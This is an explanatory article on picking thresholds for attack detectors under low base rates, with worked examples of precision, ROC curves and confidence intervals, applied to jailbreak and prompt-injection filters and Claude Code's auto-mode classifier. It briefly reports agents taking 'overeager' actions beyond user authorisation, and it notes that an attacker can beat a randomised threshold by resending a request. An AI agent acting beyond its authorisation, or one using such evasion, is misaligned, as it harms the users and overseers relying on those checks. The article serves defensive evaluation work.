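# Choosing a detection threshold by expected cost when attacks are rare

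## What a threshold decides and why rare attacks make it hard

In computer security, a detector is a program that reads an item of traffic and gives it a score, with higher scores for items that look more suspicious. The item may be a network connection, an email, a request to a chatbot, or an action that an AI agent is about to take. Someone has to pick a threshold, and the system flags any item that scores at or above it. Many systems block the items they flag.

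Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, screen their traffic this way, mostly for two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce something its makers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads for someone, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model do the attacker's task instead of its own. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. Most of these also output a continuous score, so they need a threshold to turn it into a decision. Some detectors come with a default threshold. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran two off-the-shelf prompt-injection detectors at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, because users get that setting if they change nothing. There is no reason to expect 0.5 to suit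 any particular stream of traffic.

Every item is either an attack or benign, and the system either flags it or lets it through, so there are four outcomes. The system is correct when it flags an attack or lets a benign item through. It is wrong when it lets an attack through (a missed attack) or stops a benign item (a false block).

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that the system flags. One minus the TPR is the miss rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the system flags. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the TPR or FPR, and raising it can never increase them. Each threshold gives one pair of these rates, called its operating point, and sweeping the threshold traces every pair the detector can achieve. Moving the threshold does not improve the detector's ability to tell attacks from benign items.

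Both rates depend on what counts as an item and what counts as an attack. Someone who tries twenty wordings of the same jailbreak in one conversation has made twenty attacks if each request is an item, but only one if each conversation is. An item is benign if it doesn't contain the kind of attack the detector is meant to catch. For example, *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) counts any request without a prompt injection as benign, even if it is toxic or breaks the provider's rules in some other way.

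### One million requests, one hundred attacks

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks and 999,900 are benign. The base rate, or prevalence, written π, is the share of all items that are attacks, so here π = 0.0001. The service's detector has four candidate thresholds, from A, the strictest, to D, the loosest. The last column of the table gives the precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks.

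| Operating point | FPR | TPR | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.70 | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.065 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.009 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.97 | 97 | 3 | 49,995 | 0.002 |

At point C, the system catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign requests. Those rates look excellent on their own, but 1% of 999,900 benign requests is 9,999 false alarms, compared with only 90 attacks caught. About 111 of every 112 requests that the system blocks are therefore benign.

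Accuracy, the share of all requests handled correctly, does not help here. A system that flags nothing is correct on 99.99% of requests. Point A produces 160 errors a day (60 missed attacks and 100 false blocks), so switching the detector off would improve accuracy.

The numbers are made up, but they are not far from those reported for real detectors. Jacob and colleagues trained a prompt-injection detector that caught 65.3% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% on their benchmark, which is close to point B. PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4% at the same FPR. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system against jailbreaks that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, where its predecessor had refused 0.38%. On a million requests, that would be 500 flagged and 3,800 refused, compared with about 140 flagged at point A and about 1,070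 at point B.

### Bayes' rule for precision

The table's last column follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Among N items there are πN attacks, and the system flags a share TPR of them. There are (1 − π)N benign items, and the system flags a share FPR of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning the probability of a flag given an attack into the probability of an attack given a flag. It is easier to see what is going on if one writes it as odds, real attacks among the flags against false blocks:

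precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first factor depends on the traffic and the second on the operating point. At π = 0.0001 the first factor is 1/9,999, so the TPR has to be 9,999 times the FPR for half of all flags to be real attacks. The TPR is 4,000 times the FPR at A, 700 times at B, 90 times at C, and a little over 19 times at D.

TPR and FPR are each calculated within a single class, so they don't change when attacks become rarer, as long as the attacks and the benign items themselves look the same as before. Precision, however, falls. At point C, it would be 0.99 on a test set split evenly between attacks and benign requests, but it is 0.009 on the service's real traffic.

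Shire and Kim did this calculation for two language models that they had trained to detect prompt injections. Both had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, above 0.98 on test data similar to their training data. With nine benign inputs to each injection, the better model had a precision of 0.893. At 999 to 1, which Shire and Kim call realistic, its precision was 0.070. The other model's precision fell from 0.813 to 0.038. At the invented service's rate of one attack in 10,000, the formula gives the better model a precision of about 0.007, slightly worse than at point C.

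### Axelsson's argument

People tend to judge an alarm by how accurate the test is and to forget how rare the condition is. Psychologists and statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to the systems that watch computers and networks for break-ins. He begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and for 99% of healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. (The base rate there is the invented service's, and the test is a slightly better version of point C.)

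He then imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its logs grow by about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each describing one logged action. He supposes there are two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. That makes 20 attack records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, looks at the alarms.

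If the detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same FPR, 58% are real. But at an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson groups the records by tens into 100,000 "events" a day, so this higher FPR produces 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

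From this he concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that recognising intrusions matters much less. In the odds formula, TPR cannot go above 1, so better detection can improve the odds by a factor of at most about 1.4 if the detector already catches 70% of intrusions. FPR, however, can keep falling by factors of ten. On the invented service, if the detector at point A caught all 100 attacks with the same FPR, precision would rise from 0.29 to 0.50. If instead it still missed 60 attacks but its FPR fell tenfold, precision would rise to 0.80.

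(A warning about words: Axelsson mostly uses "false alarm rate" for the FPR, but in places he uses it for the share of alarms that are false. At point B the first is 0.1% and the second is over 93%. Anyone reading a vendor's claim about false alarms should find out which one it is.)

The exact requirement depends on the made-up installation. Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. If intrusions were ten times as common, an FPR ten times as high would give about the same precision. Under any assumptions, though, precision reaches one half only when the FPR falls to roughly π times the TPR. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, the FPR has to be below 1 in 10,000 before most flags are right.

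Only a few detectors of the time came close to that. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement and found that several systems had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. He doubted how far the test results would carry over to real use, partly because the best-known evaluation, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, had varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the background traffic.

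Background traffic is a concern because some benign items, usually called hard negatives, look very much like attacks. In April 2026 Google described a search for prompt injections in a large public archive of web pages. False positives swamped the search, and many of the hits were research papers, security articles and educational posts about prompt injection. A detector can have a very low FPR on everyday text and still do badly on pages like these. The base-rate problem also applies unchanged to AI systems. Jacob and colleagues give it as the reason a prompt-injection detector needs an extremely low FPR, especially if it also screens chatbot conversations, which almost never contain an injection.

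### Low precision is not a fault in itself

Axelsson thought a detector would be useless if most of its alarms were false, because a security officer who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore them, even when there was time to investigate every one. He acknowledged that he had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this. He relied on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

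This is a serious argument for a system that sends its alarms to a person, and nothing in the later work on prompt injections weakens it. But a filter that blocks automatically has no officer for false alarms to wear down. The burden falls on the people whose requests it wrongly blocks, and it depends on how many of them there are and how much each block harms them. Precision measures neither. At point B, precision is only 0.065, yet 999 of every 1,000 benign requests go through. Accepting 1,000 false blocks a day to stop 70 attacks is probably worthwhile if a successful attack empties a customer's account, but surely not if it gets a rude poem out of the chatbot.

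False blocks have costs. Shire and Kim point out that when a model refuses a harmless request, the user can sometimes rephrase it and get an answer, whereas an input blocked by a filter never reaches the model. A false block may also stop an agent halfway through a job. These costs need to be weighed against the cost of missed attacks, and a precision figure doesn't include either.

Precision also does not measure how many attacks get through, so maximising it alone is a poor way to choose a threshold. Point A has the best precision of the four points but misses 60 of every 100 attacks. A still higher threshold, at which the system flagged only one blatant attack a day, would have a precision of 1 but miss 99 of every 100.

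Axelsson also considered the probability that an item is benign when there is no alarm. He found it close to 1 for any plausible detector and saw no cause for concern. On the invented service, 99.994% of the requests that pass at point A are benign, but the figure would be 99.99% with no detector at all. It is high almost entirely because attacks are rare, and 60 attacks a day still get through. Whether 60 is a cause for concern depends on what each can do, so this is where it matters most that his calculation has no term for costs. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined the detector's pairs of TPR and FPR with the costs of errors into a single expected cost, and used that to work out how best to operate a detector.

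Choosing a threshold by expected cost takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to collect scored examples of attacks and benign traffic, because every later number depends on them. The second is to use the scores to draw curves that show every available operating point. Someone then has to put a cost on a missed attack and on a false block, preferably before seeing which threshold those costs lead to. Given the base rate, the curves and the costs, finding the threshold with the lowest expected cost is simple arithmetic. The result then needs testing against wrong guesses about the attack rate or the costs, against attackers who adapt, and against live traffic. The final step is a report, which should let readers whose costs are different choose a different threshold.

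## Collecting test data: which examples and how many

Testing a detector means collecting items, running the detector on each to get a score, and labeling each as an attack or benign. The tester has to make some decisions before collecting the items, because error rates can't be interpreted without knowing what they are rates of.

### What one item is

The natural unit to count is whatever the system blocks. A filter in front of a chatbot blocks requests, while a team that suspends abusive users blocks accounts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses a single action as the unit and counts a chain of commands joined together as one action. Fixed rules approve file reads and edits inside the project before they reach the classifier,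 so a rate can be calculated over all actions or only over those that reach the classifier.

The base rate, the FPR and the costs all have to refer to the same unit. Suppose the invented service's million requests come from 200,000 accounts, and five of those accounts send all 100 attacks. The base rate is then 1 in 10,000 per request but 1 in 40,000 per account. At point C, a benign request has a 1% chance of being falsely blocked, so a benign account that sends five requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. Combining the per-account FPR with the per-request base rate would give a precision that is correct for neither requests nor accounts. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) has a similar warning about network intrusion detectors, some of which judge single packets and others whole flows of traffic.

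Block rates can differ greatly between actions and sessions. Anthropic reports that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of benign actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, but false blocks alone could produce a similar figure. If errors are independent, a session with 26 checked benign actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. The cost of a false block also depends on the unit. A wrongly blocked action usually means one retry for the agent, whereas ending the whole session would be much worse.

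### Attempts and successes

An attack can mean an attempt or a success. A modern chatbot usually refuses an old jailbreak, with or without a detector. If the test counts only successes, it measures the model and the detector together, and the model may be stopping nearly all the attacks by itself.

This happened in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with auto mode's checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The result is good for users, but it provides almost no evidence of how many injections the checks catch.

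For choosing a threshold, it is usually better to count all attempts rather than only successful attacks, because the detector has to score an item before anyone knows whether the attack will succeed. The cost of a missed attack is then an average over all attempts, including those that would have failed anyway. The invented service's 100 attacks a day are attempts. Recording which attempts succeed when nothing blocks them is still useful, since a detector may be worse at catching those than the clumsy ones.

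With agents, there may be no attacker. The auto-mode classifier mainly looks for "overeager" actions, where the agent goes further than the user authorised. Whether deleting a branch is overeager depends on what the user said earlier in the session, so the labeller needs the whole conversation, not just the command.

### Why a test set can be full of attacks

At a base rate of one attack in 10,000 requests, a random sample would need about three million labeled requests to yield 300 attacks. Collecting attacks and benign requests separately, in whatever ratio is convenient, takes far less labeling.

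If the share of attacks in the test set differs from the real base rate, the test set's own precision is useless. The TPR and FPR are unaffected because each depends on only one class, so precision can be calculated by putting them into the precision formula with the real base rate.

All of this assumes that the attacks in the test set resemble the attacks the service receives, and that the benign items resemble its benign traffic. For benign items, a random sample of logged traffic comes close. The difficulty is that hard negatives, the benign items that look like attacks, may be too rare in a random sample for anyone to measure how often the detector flags them. So it makes sense to collect extra ones, but to keep them as a separate stratum and weight them by their real share of traffic, w:

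FPR = w × FPR(hard negatives) + (1 − w) × FPR(other benign items)

Suppose that hard negatives are 0.5% of the service's benign requests, and that at point C the detector flags 40% of them and 0.8% of other benign requests. Weighting these rates by each group's share of benign requests gives an FPR of 1.0%, as in the table. A half-and-half mix would have given 20.4%. Leaving out hard negatives would have given 0.8%, which is close to 1.0%, but the tester would have missed that people who send such requests get blocked 40% of the time. The benign mix also affects precision, because precision depends on the FPR.

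Even ordinary-looking benign texts can differ a lot in how often they trigger false positives. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal signals, on several models. The benign test texts came in equal numbers from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Dolly (general instructions) and hotel reviews. In the version built on Gemma-3, BoolQ and Dolly accounted for most of the false positives. Testing only on hotel reviews would have made that detector look much better than it was.

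A representative sample of attacks is harder to collect, because nobody has a complete log of them and next month's may be different. But a tester can keep families of attack separate. The same Gemma-3 version missed all 140 prompt injections in one collection that Azov and colleagues had typeset as images, but only about 1% of the 306 in another. Its miss rate over all visual attacks was 29%, far from its rate on either collection.

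Pooling can also hide a high miss rate on a hard family if an easy family has many more examples. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go. The pooled miss rate would be 6.3%, because there are about nineteen times as many synthetic examples. Someone will eventually have to weight the families by how common they expect each to be, but those weights are guesses, and they are easier to revise if the separate rates are kept.

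### How many items it takes

A detector that flags none of n benign test items may still have a true FPR above zero. If the true FPR is p and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if there are no false positives in n items, we can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for any n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

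A tester therefore needs 3,000 benign items with no false positives to claim an FPR below 0.1%, and 30,000 to claim Point A's FPR of 0.01%.

At low base rates, precision depends heavily on whether a false positive rate measured as zero is really zero. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) works through a medical test for a condition that one person in 250,000 has. With no false positives in 13,000 people, the estimated precision is 100%, but a single false positive would lower it to 4.9%. When none are observed, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the false positive rate at 3 in 13,000, which gives a precision of 1.7%, so the same data are compatible with a perfect test and with one whose positives are nearly all wrong.

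When there are some errors, the rate needs a confidence interval. The textbook one, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is a bad choice here because it has zero width when there are zero errors and can be unreliable even in large samples. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that, when the true rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% Wald interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

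Two better intervals are in common use. For x errors in n items, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from the rate at which x or more errors would have a 2.5% chance to the rate at which x or fewer would. Software finds these limits from the beta distribution, where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the distribution lies:

lower = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1)  upper = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

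(When x is zero, the lower limit is zero.) Statisticians call this interval "exact", but as *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains, that means it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more. It errs on the wide side. The Wilson interval is usually a little narrower and needs only a calculator. With r = x/n and z = 1.96, it is

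[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Auto mode provides two realistic examples. Its FPR of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions means about 40 false positives, and its miss rate of 17% on 52 overeager actions means 9 misses. (Anthropic gives percentages rather than counts. The 6.6% miss rate it reports for the classifier's first stage isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so some figures may be averages over several runs.)

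| Errors | Observed rate | Clopper-Pearson 95% | Wilson 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 3,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% | 0% to 0.13% |
| 40 in 10,000 | 0.40% | 0.29% to 0.54% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| 9 in 52 | 17.3% | 8.2% to 30.3% | 9.4% to 29.7% |

The interval in the first row extends slightly above 0.1% because it is two-sided, with 2.5% on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. The two-sided version of the rule is about 3.7/n. Azov and colleagues use it to get an upper limit of 0.8% for zero false positives in 460 images.

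If the invented service had a detector with these results, it could expect 2,900 to 5,400 false blocks a day and 8 to 30 missed attacks. The first range is tolerable for planning, but the top of the second is nearly four times the bottom, which makes any estimate of the cost of missed attacks uncertain too. Missed attacks are usually harder to estimate because a tester can nearly always get more benign traffic, while examples of attacks are harder to find. Anthropic, for example, could include an overeager action only if the agent had attempted something dangerous in a real session and someone had captured and labelled it.

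Small attack sets also make it hard to compare thresholds. With 52 attacks, the expected number of misses is about 5 at point C and 2 at point D. The Wilson intervals for the corresponding miss rates are 4% to 21% and 1% to 13%. Moving from C to D adds about 40,000 false blocks a day, and 52 attacks are too few to estimate precisely how many more attacks the service would catch.

*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) suggests choosing the sample size by relative error, because a margin of one percentage point is fine for a rate of 20% but useless for a rate of 0.1%. Estimating a rate p to within 40% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 3.84 × (1 − p) / (0.16 × p) items. That is about 220 attacks for point C's miss rate of 10%, and 780 for point D's 3%. For point B's FPR of 0.1%, the paper's table gives 25,000 items with the Wilson interval and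 34,000 with Clopper-Pearson. Point A's FPR needs ten times as many.

The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent items, which is often smaller than the number of items in the test set. The 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs evaluation were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the success rate after zero successes is closer to 3/72 (4%) than to 3/720 (0.4%). Likewise, fifty rewordings of one jailbreak provide much less information than fifty different jailbreaks.

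### Separate data for choosing and for reporting

If a tester sets the threshold just above the highest score among 1,000 benign items, the FPR on those items is necessarily zero. The next benign request still has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher.

The same thing happens with misses when a team tries several versions of a detector and keeps the best. Ten versions that each have a true miss rate of 17% would miss about 9 of 52 attacks on average. If chance affected each version independently, the best of the ten would typically miss about 5, and the team would report a miss rate just under 10%. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of one detector tend to miss the same attacks. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage of its classifier, compare alternative designs and report the results. The reported miss rates are therefore probably slightly too low,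 though outsiders can't tell by how much.

The standard protection is to divide the data into three parts. Developers fit the detector on a training set and choose the threshold on a second set. They then make no further changes and measure the error rates once, on a test set they have not yet used. Dividing by user, date or attack family is better than dividing at random, because a random split puts near-copies of the same jailbreak in different parts.

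Anthropic later did something close to this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo gave Anthropic attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Anthropic says Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is much better evidence of improvement than a retest on the attacks Anthropic had already seen.

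When attacks are scarce, a three-way split leaves too few in each set. Splitting 52 actions into two sets of 26 would make both nearly useless. One alternative is to choose the threshold on four fifths of the data, count errors on the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth until every item has been tested once. Another is to choose the threshold from benign items alone by setting a limit on the FPR, which leaves all the attacks for measuring misses. This second method is simple and quite common, but it ignores the cost of missed attacks when choosing the threshold.

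Splitting the data removes the optimism, but the threshold can still be wrong for different traffic. Azov and colleagues kept three separate sets and required an FPR of at most 0.1% on the set they used to choose thresholds. For text, that allowed at most 14 false positives in 14,292 benign items. On the test set, the Gemma-3 version flagged 36 of 600 benign items, or 6%. Chance can't plausibly explain a sixtyfold difference. A more likely explanation is that almost all of the 14,292 items were exam questions and the test items were not.

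### When some of the benign items are attacks

Testers often treat a random sample of traffic as benign, on the grounds that attacks are so rare. At a base rate of 0.0001 this mislabels only one item in 10,000, which sounds harmless. But a good detector flags precisely those items. If a share m of the "benign" set is really attacks, then

measured FPR = (1 − m) × FPR + m × TPR

Attacks mislabelled as benign distort the measured FPR more when the detector is better. For the invented service, with a full day's traffic labelled benign, m is 0.0001. At point C the error is negligible because only 90 of about 10,000 flags are real attacks. At point A there are 100 real false positives and 40 attacks, so the measured FPR is 40% too high. A much better detector, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.00001, would have 10 real false positives and 90 correctly flagged attacks, so its measured FPR would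 be ten times the true one.

This may have affected auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the 10,000 real actions for dangerous ones. If ten of them were dangerous, and the classifier caught them at its usual rate, about 8 of the 40 "false" positives were correct.

Fixing this takes little work, because only the flagged items matter much. At point A, someone would have to reread 140 requests out of a million. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues more generally that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives. The reviewer should see some unflagged items too, and should not know which items the detector flagged, or they may be tempted to side with the detector.

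Using another model to label the examples is risky. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared automated labels of jailbreak success with 600 human ones. The automated labels missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly marked 2.3% of the failures as successes. If an automated labeller wrongly marked 2.3% of the invented service's benign requests as attacks, it would mislabel about 23,000 of them every day, while correctly labelling at most 100 real attacks.

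Labeling mistakes in the attack set inflate the measured miss rate. If 5% of the "attacks" are really benign, the detector appears to miss the ones it correctly ignores, and point D's measured miss rate rises from 3% to 7.6%. With only a few dozen attacks in the set, evaluators should read every one the detector missed.

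## Sweeping the threshold and drawing the ROC curve

Once every test item has a score and a label, one pass through the data gives the operating point for every possible threshold. Plotting TPR against FPR for all these points gives the ROC curve. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection theory. An early paper in that field, *The theory of signal detectability* by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), analyzes how an observer watching a varying voltage should decide whether it is a signal plus noise or only noise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, Swets borrowed the theory from wartime radar experts. He adapted it to human perception and later to medical diagnosis.

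### One pass through the scores

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an algorithm that amounts to this:

1. Sort the items from the highest score to the lowest. Start with the threshold above all of them, where the system flags nothing, and plot the point (0, 0).
2. Lower the threshold to the next distinct score. Count the attacks and the benign items that have exactly this score, and add them to two running totals.
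3. Divide the first total by the number of attacks to get the TPR, and the second by the number of benign items to get the FPR. Plot the point and write the threshold next to it.
4. Repeat until there are no scores left. The last point is always (1, 1), where the system flags everything.

Straight lines then join the points. Here is the procedure on ten made-up items, five attacks and five benign.

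| Threshold | Items with this score | Attacks flagged | Benign items flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.97 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | attack | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.93 | attack | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.88 | attack | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | benign | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.66 | attack and benign | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.52 | benign | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | attack | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
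| 0.23 | benign | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | benign | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The curve moves up for each attack and right for each benign item. At 0.66 an attack and a benign item have the same score, so the curve moves up and right together along a sloped segment. A program that took tied items one at a time, attack first, would plot an overly optimistic point, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, that no threshold can produce. Taking the benign item first would make the curve look too pessimistic. Ties matter most when scores are coarse. If a detector rates suspicion from 1 to 10, its curve has at most ten steps, however many items are in the test. A detector that answers only yes or no has a single point. Drummond and Holte, in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*, join that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines.

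The thresholds are worth writing down because they can't be recovered from the curve. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged (*A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem*, 2023). For example, squaring every score in the table would change all the thresholds but none of the points on the curve. The curve depends only on how the detector ranks the items, so it provides no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack.

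### Reading the curve

A perfect detector's curve would pass through the top-left corner, where the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0. The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) shows the results of random guessing. For example, a system that flagged 30% of items at random would catch 30% of attacks and stop 30% of benign items.

The slope of the curve at any score is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among attacks than among benign items. When the curve comes from test data, each straight segment covers a band of scores. Its slope is the share of all attacks that fall in the band divided by the share of all benign items that do, as *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) explains. The invented service's four thresholds divide its million requests into five bands.

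| Score band | Attacks | Benign requests | Slope | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and above | 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 29% |
| B up to A | 30 | 900 | 333 | 3.2% |
| C up to B | 20 | 8,999 | 22 | 0.22% |
| D up to C | 7 | 39,996 | 1.75 | 0.017% |
| below D | 3 | 949,905 | 0.03 | 0.0003% |

Multiplying the slope by the base-rate odds, 1 to 9,999, gives the odds that a request in the band is an attack. This is more useful than precision to someone thinking of loosening the threshold. At point C about one flag in 112 is an attack, but that average includes the easy catches above A and B. Of the extra flags that come from moving from B to C, only one in 451 is an attack. (The threshold with the lowest expected cost depends on comparing these slopes with the two costs.)

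In this table the slope falls steadily as the score falls, so the curve is concave. According to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018), a curve is concave exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, and curves drawn from test data usually fail this condition somewhere. The ten-item curve fails it because it runs flat from 0.88 to 0.81 and then climbs again, but with so few items this dent is just chance. In a large test set a dent may be real, meaning that some higher-scoring items are less likely to be attacks than some lower-scoring ones. Hard negatives are one plausible cause. If a prompt-injection detector gives its highest scores to security articles that quote several injections, the top band could contain a smaller proportion of attacks than the one below it.

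One detector dominates another if its curve is at least as high at every FPR and higher at some. It can then be run at an expected cost no higher than the other's, whatever the costs of errors and the base rate. Often the curves cross, and neither detector dominates.

### The convex hull and choosing at random

A string stretched over the top of the ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would bridge every dent and trace the upper edge of the curve's convex hull. Provost and Fawcett showed that an operating point can have the lowest expected cost, for some combination of costs and base rate, only if it lies on this edge.

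The bridges are achievable, because a system can switch between two thresholds at random. Suppose that for each request the system uses threshold C with probability q and threshold B otherwise. Its rates are then

TPR = (1 − q) × 0.70 + q × 0.90  FPR = (1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.01

Both rates change linearly with q, so the operating point moves along the straight line from B to C as q goes from 0 to 1. An FPR of 0.5% requires a q of 0.44, which gives a TPR of 0.79. The system then blocks everything that scores at or above B, 44% of what scores between B and C, and nothing that scores below C.

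Suppose a fifth threshold, between B and C, has a measured TPR of 75% at an FPR of 0.5%. The random mixture catches 79% of attacks with the same number of false blocks, so the fifth threshold can't be the best choice for anyone. All four original points are on the hull.

Randomising between two thresholds never gives a lower expected cost than always using the better of the two on that measure. It is useful mainly when the FPR has an upper limit and the scores are so coarse that this limit falls between the FPRs of two available thresholds.

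The mixture also has a weakness in security. A request that scores between C and B has a 44% chance of being blocked each time, so an attacker who sends it five times has a 98% chance of getting it through at least once. Against people who retry, the mixture catches few more attacks than point B but causes 5,000 false blocks a day instead of 1,000. Provost and Fawcett's proof is correct, but it treats each item as a separate draw, which doesn't hold when an attacker can resend the same request. Always making the same decision for the same text would help, at least until the attacker changes a word.

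Pooling is another way to deal with a dent. The tester merges neighbouring groups of scores whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower likelihood ratio, then treats the merged group as a tie. This is a form of isotonic calibration, and *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* notes that the resulting curve is the hull of the original. In the ten-item example, the hull runs straight from (0, 0.6) to (0.6, 1), so the items from 0.81 down to 0.40 (two attacks and three benign items) would all receive the same score. The paper also quotes the view that using a dented score directly is "irrational", and in medicine even "unethical". That seems too strong for dents that come from a handful of items. The hull can never lie below the measured curve, so smoothing away chance dents makes a detector look better than it is. To avoid this bias, the tester can pool on the threshold-setting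 set and measure the result on other data.

The hull can also cover several detectors at once, which was Provost and Fawcett's main purpose. Suppose that a rival to the invented detector catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% and 85% at 1%, where the original catches 70% and 90%. The curves cross at an FPR of 0.7%, where both catch 83%. At that FPR, a random mixture of the rival's 0.1% point and the original's point C would catch 87%, so the crossing is not the place to switch detectors. Drummond and Holte point out that, in general, one can infer little from a crossing about where each detector is the better choice, because it marks only a place where the two are equal and both are suboptimal. The choice depends on the slope of the line that touches both curves, here about 11. A third detector might beat each of the others at some FPR and still lie below the hull everywhere, in which case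 there is no reason to keep it.

(In *Cost Curves* (2005), Drummond and Holte use "operating point" for a combination of costs and class frequencies, not for a pair of rates. Readers who go from one literature to the other should check which is meant.)

### Making the first 1% visible

Most published ROC plots have linear axes from 0 to 1. On a plot 100 mm wide, point C is 1 mm from the left edge, B is 0.1 mm and A is 0.01 mm. A printed line is often about a third of a millimetre thick, so A and B lie inside the axis line. The 99 mm to the right of C cover thresholds at which the invented service would wrongly block more than 10,000 requests a day.

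The simplest remedy is a logarithmic FPR axis, on which every factor of ten takes up the same width. The next table gives the positions on an axis that runs from 0.001% to 100% across the same 100 mm. (The columns headed "deviate" belong to a different plot, explained below.)

| Point | FPR | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis | FPR deviate | Miss rate | Miss-rate deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
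| A | 0.01% | 0.01 mm | 20 mm | −3.72 | 60% | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1% | 0.1 mm | 40 mm | −3.09 | 30% | −0.52 |
| C | 1% | 1 mm | 60 mm | −2.33 | 10% | −1.28 |
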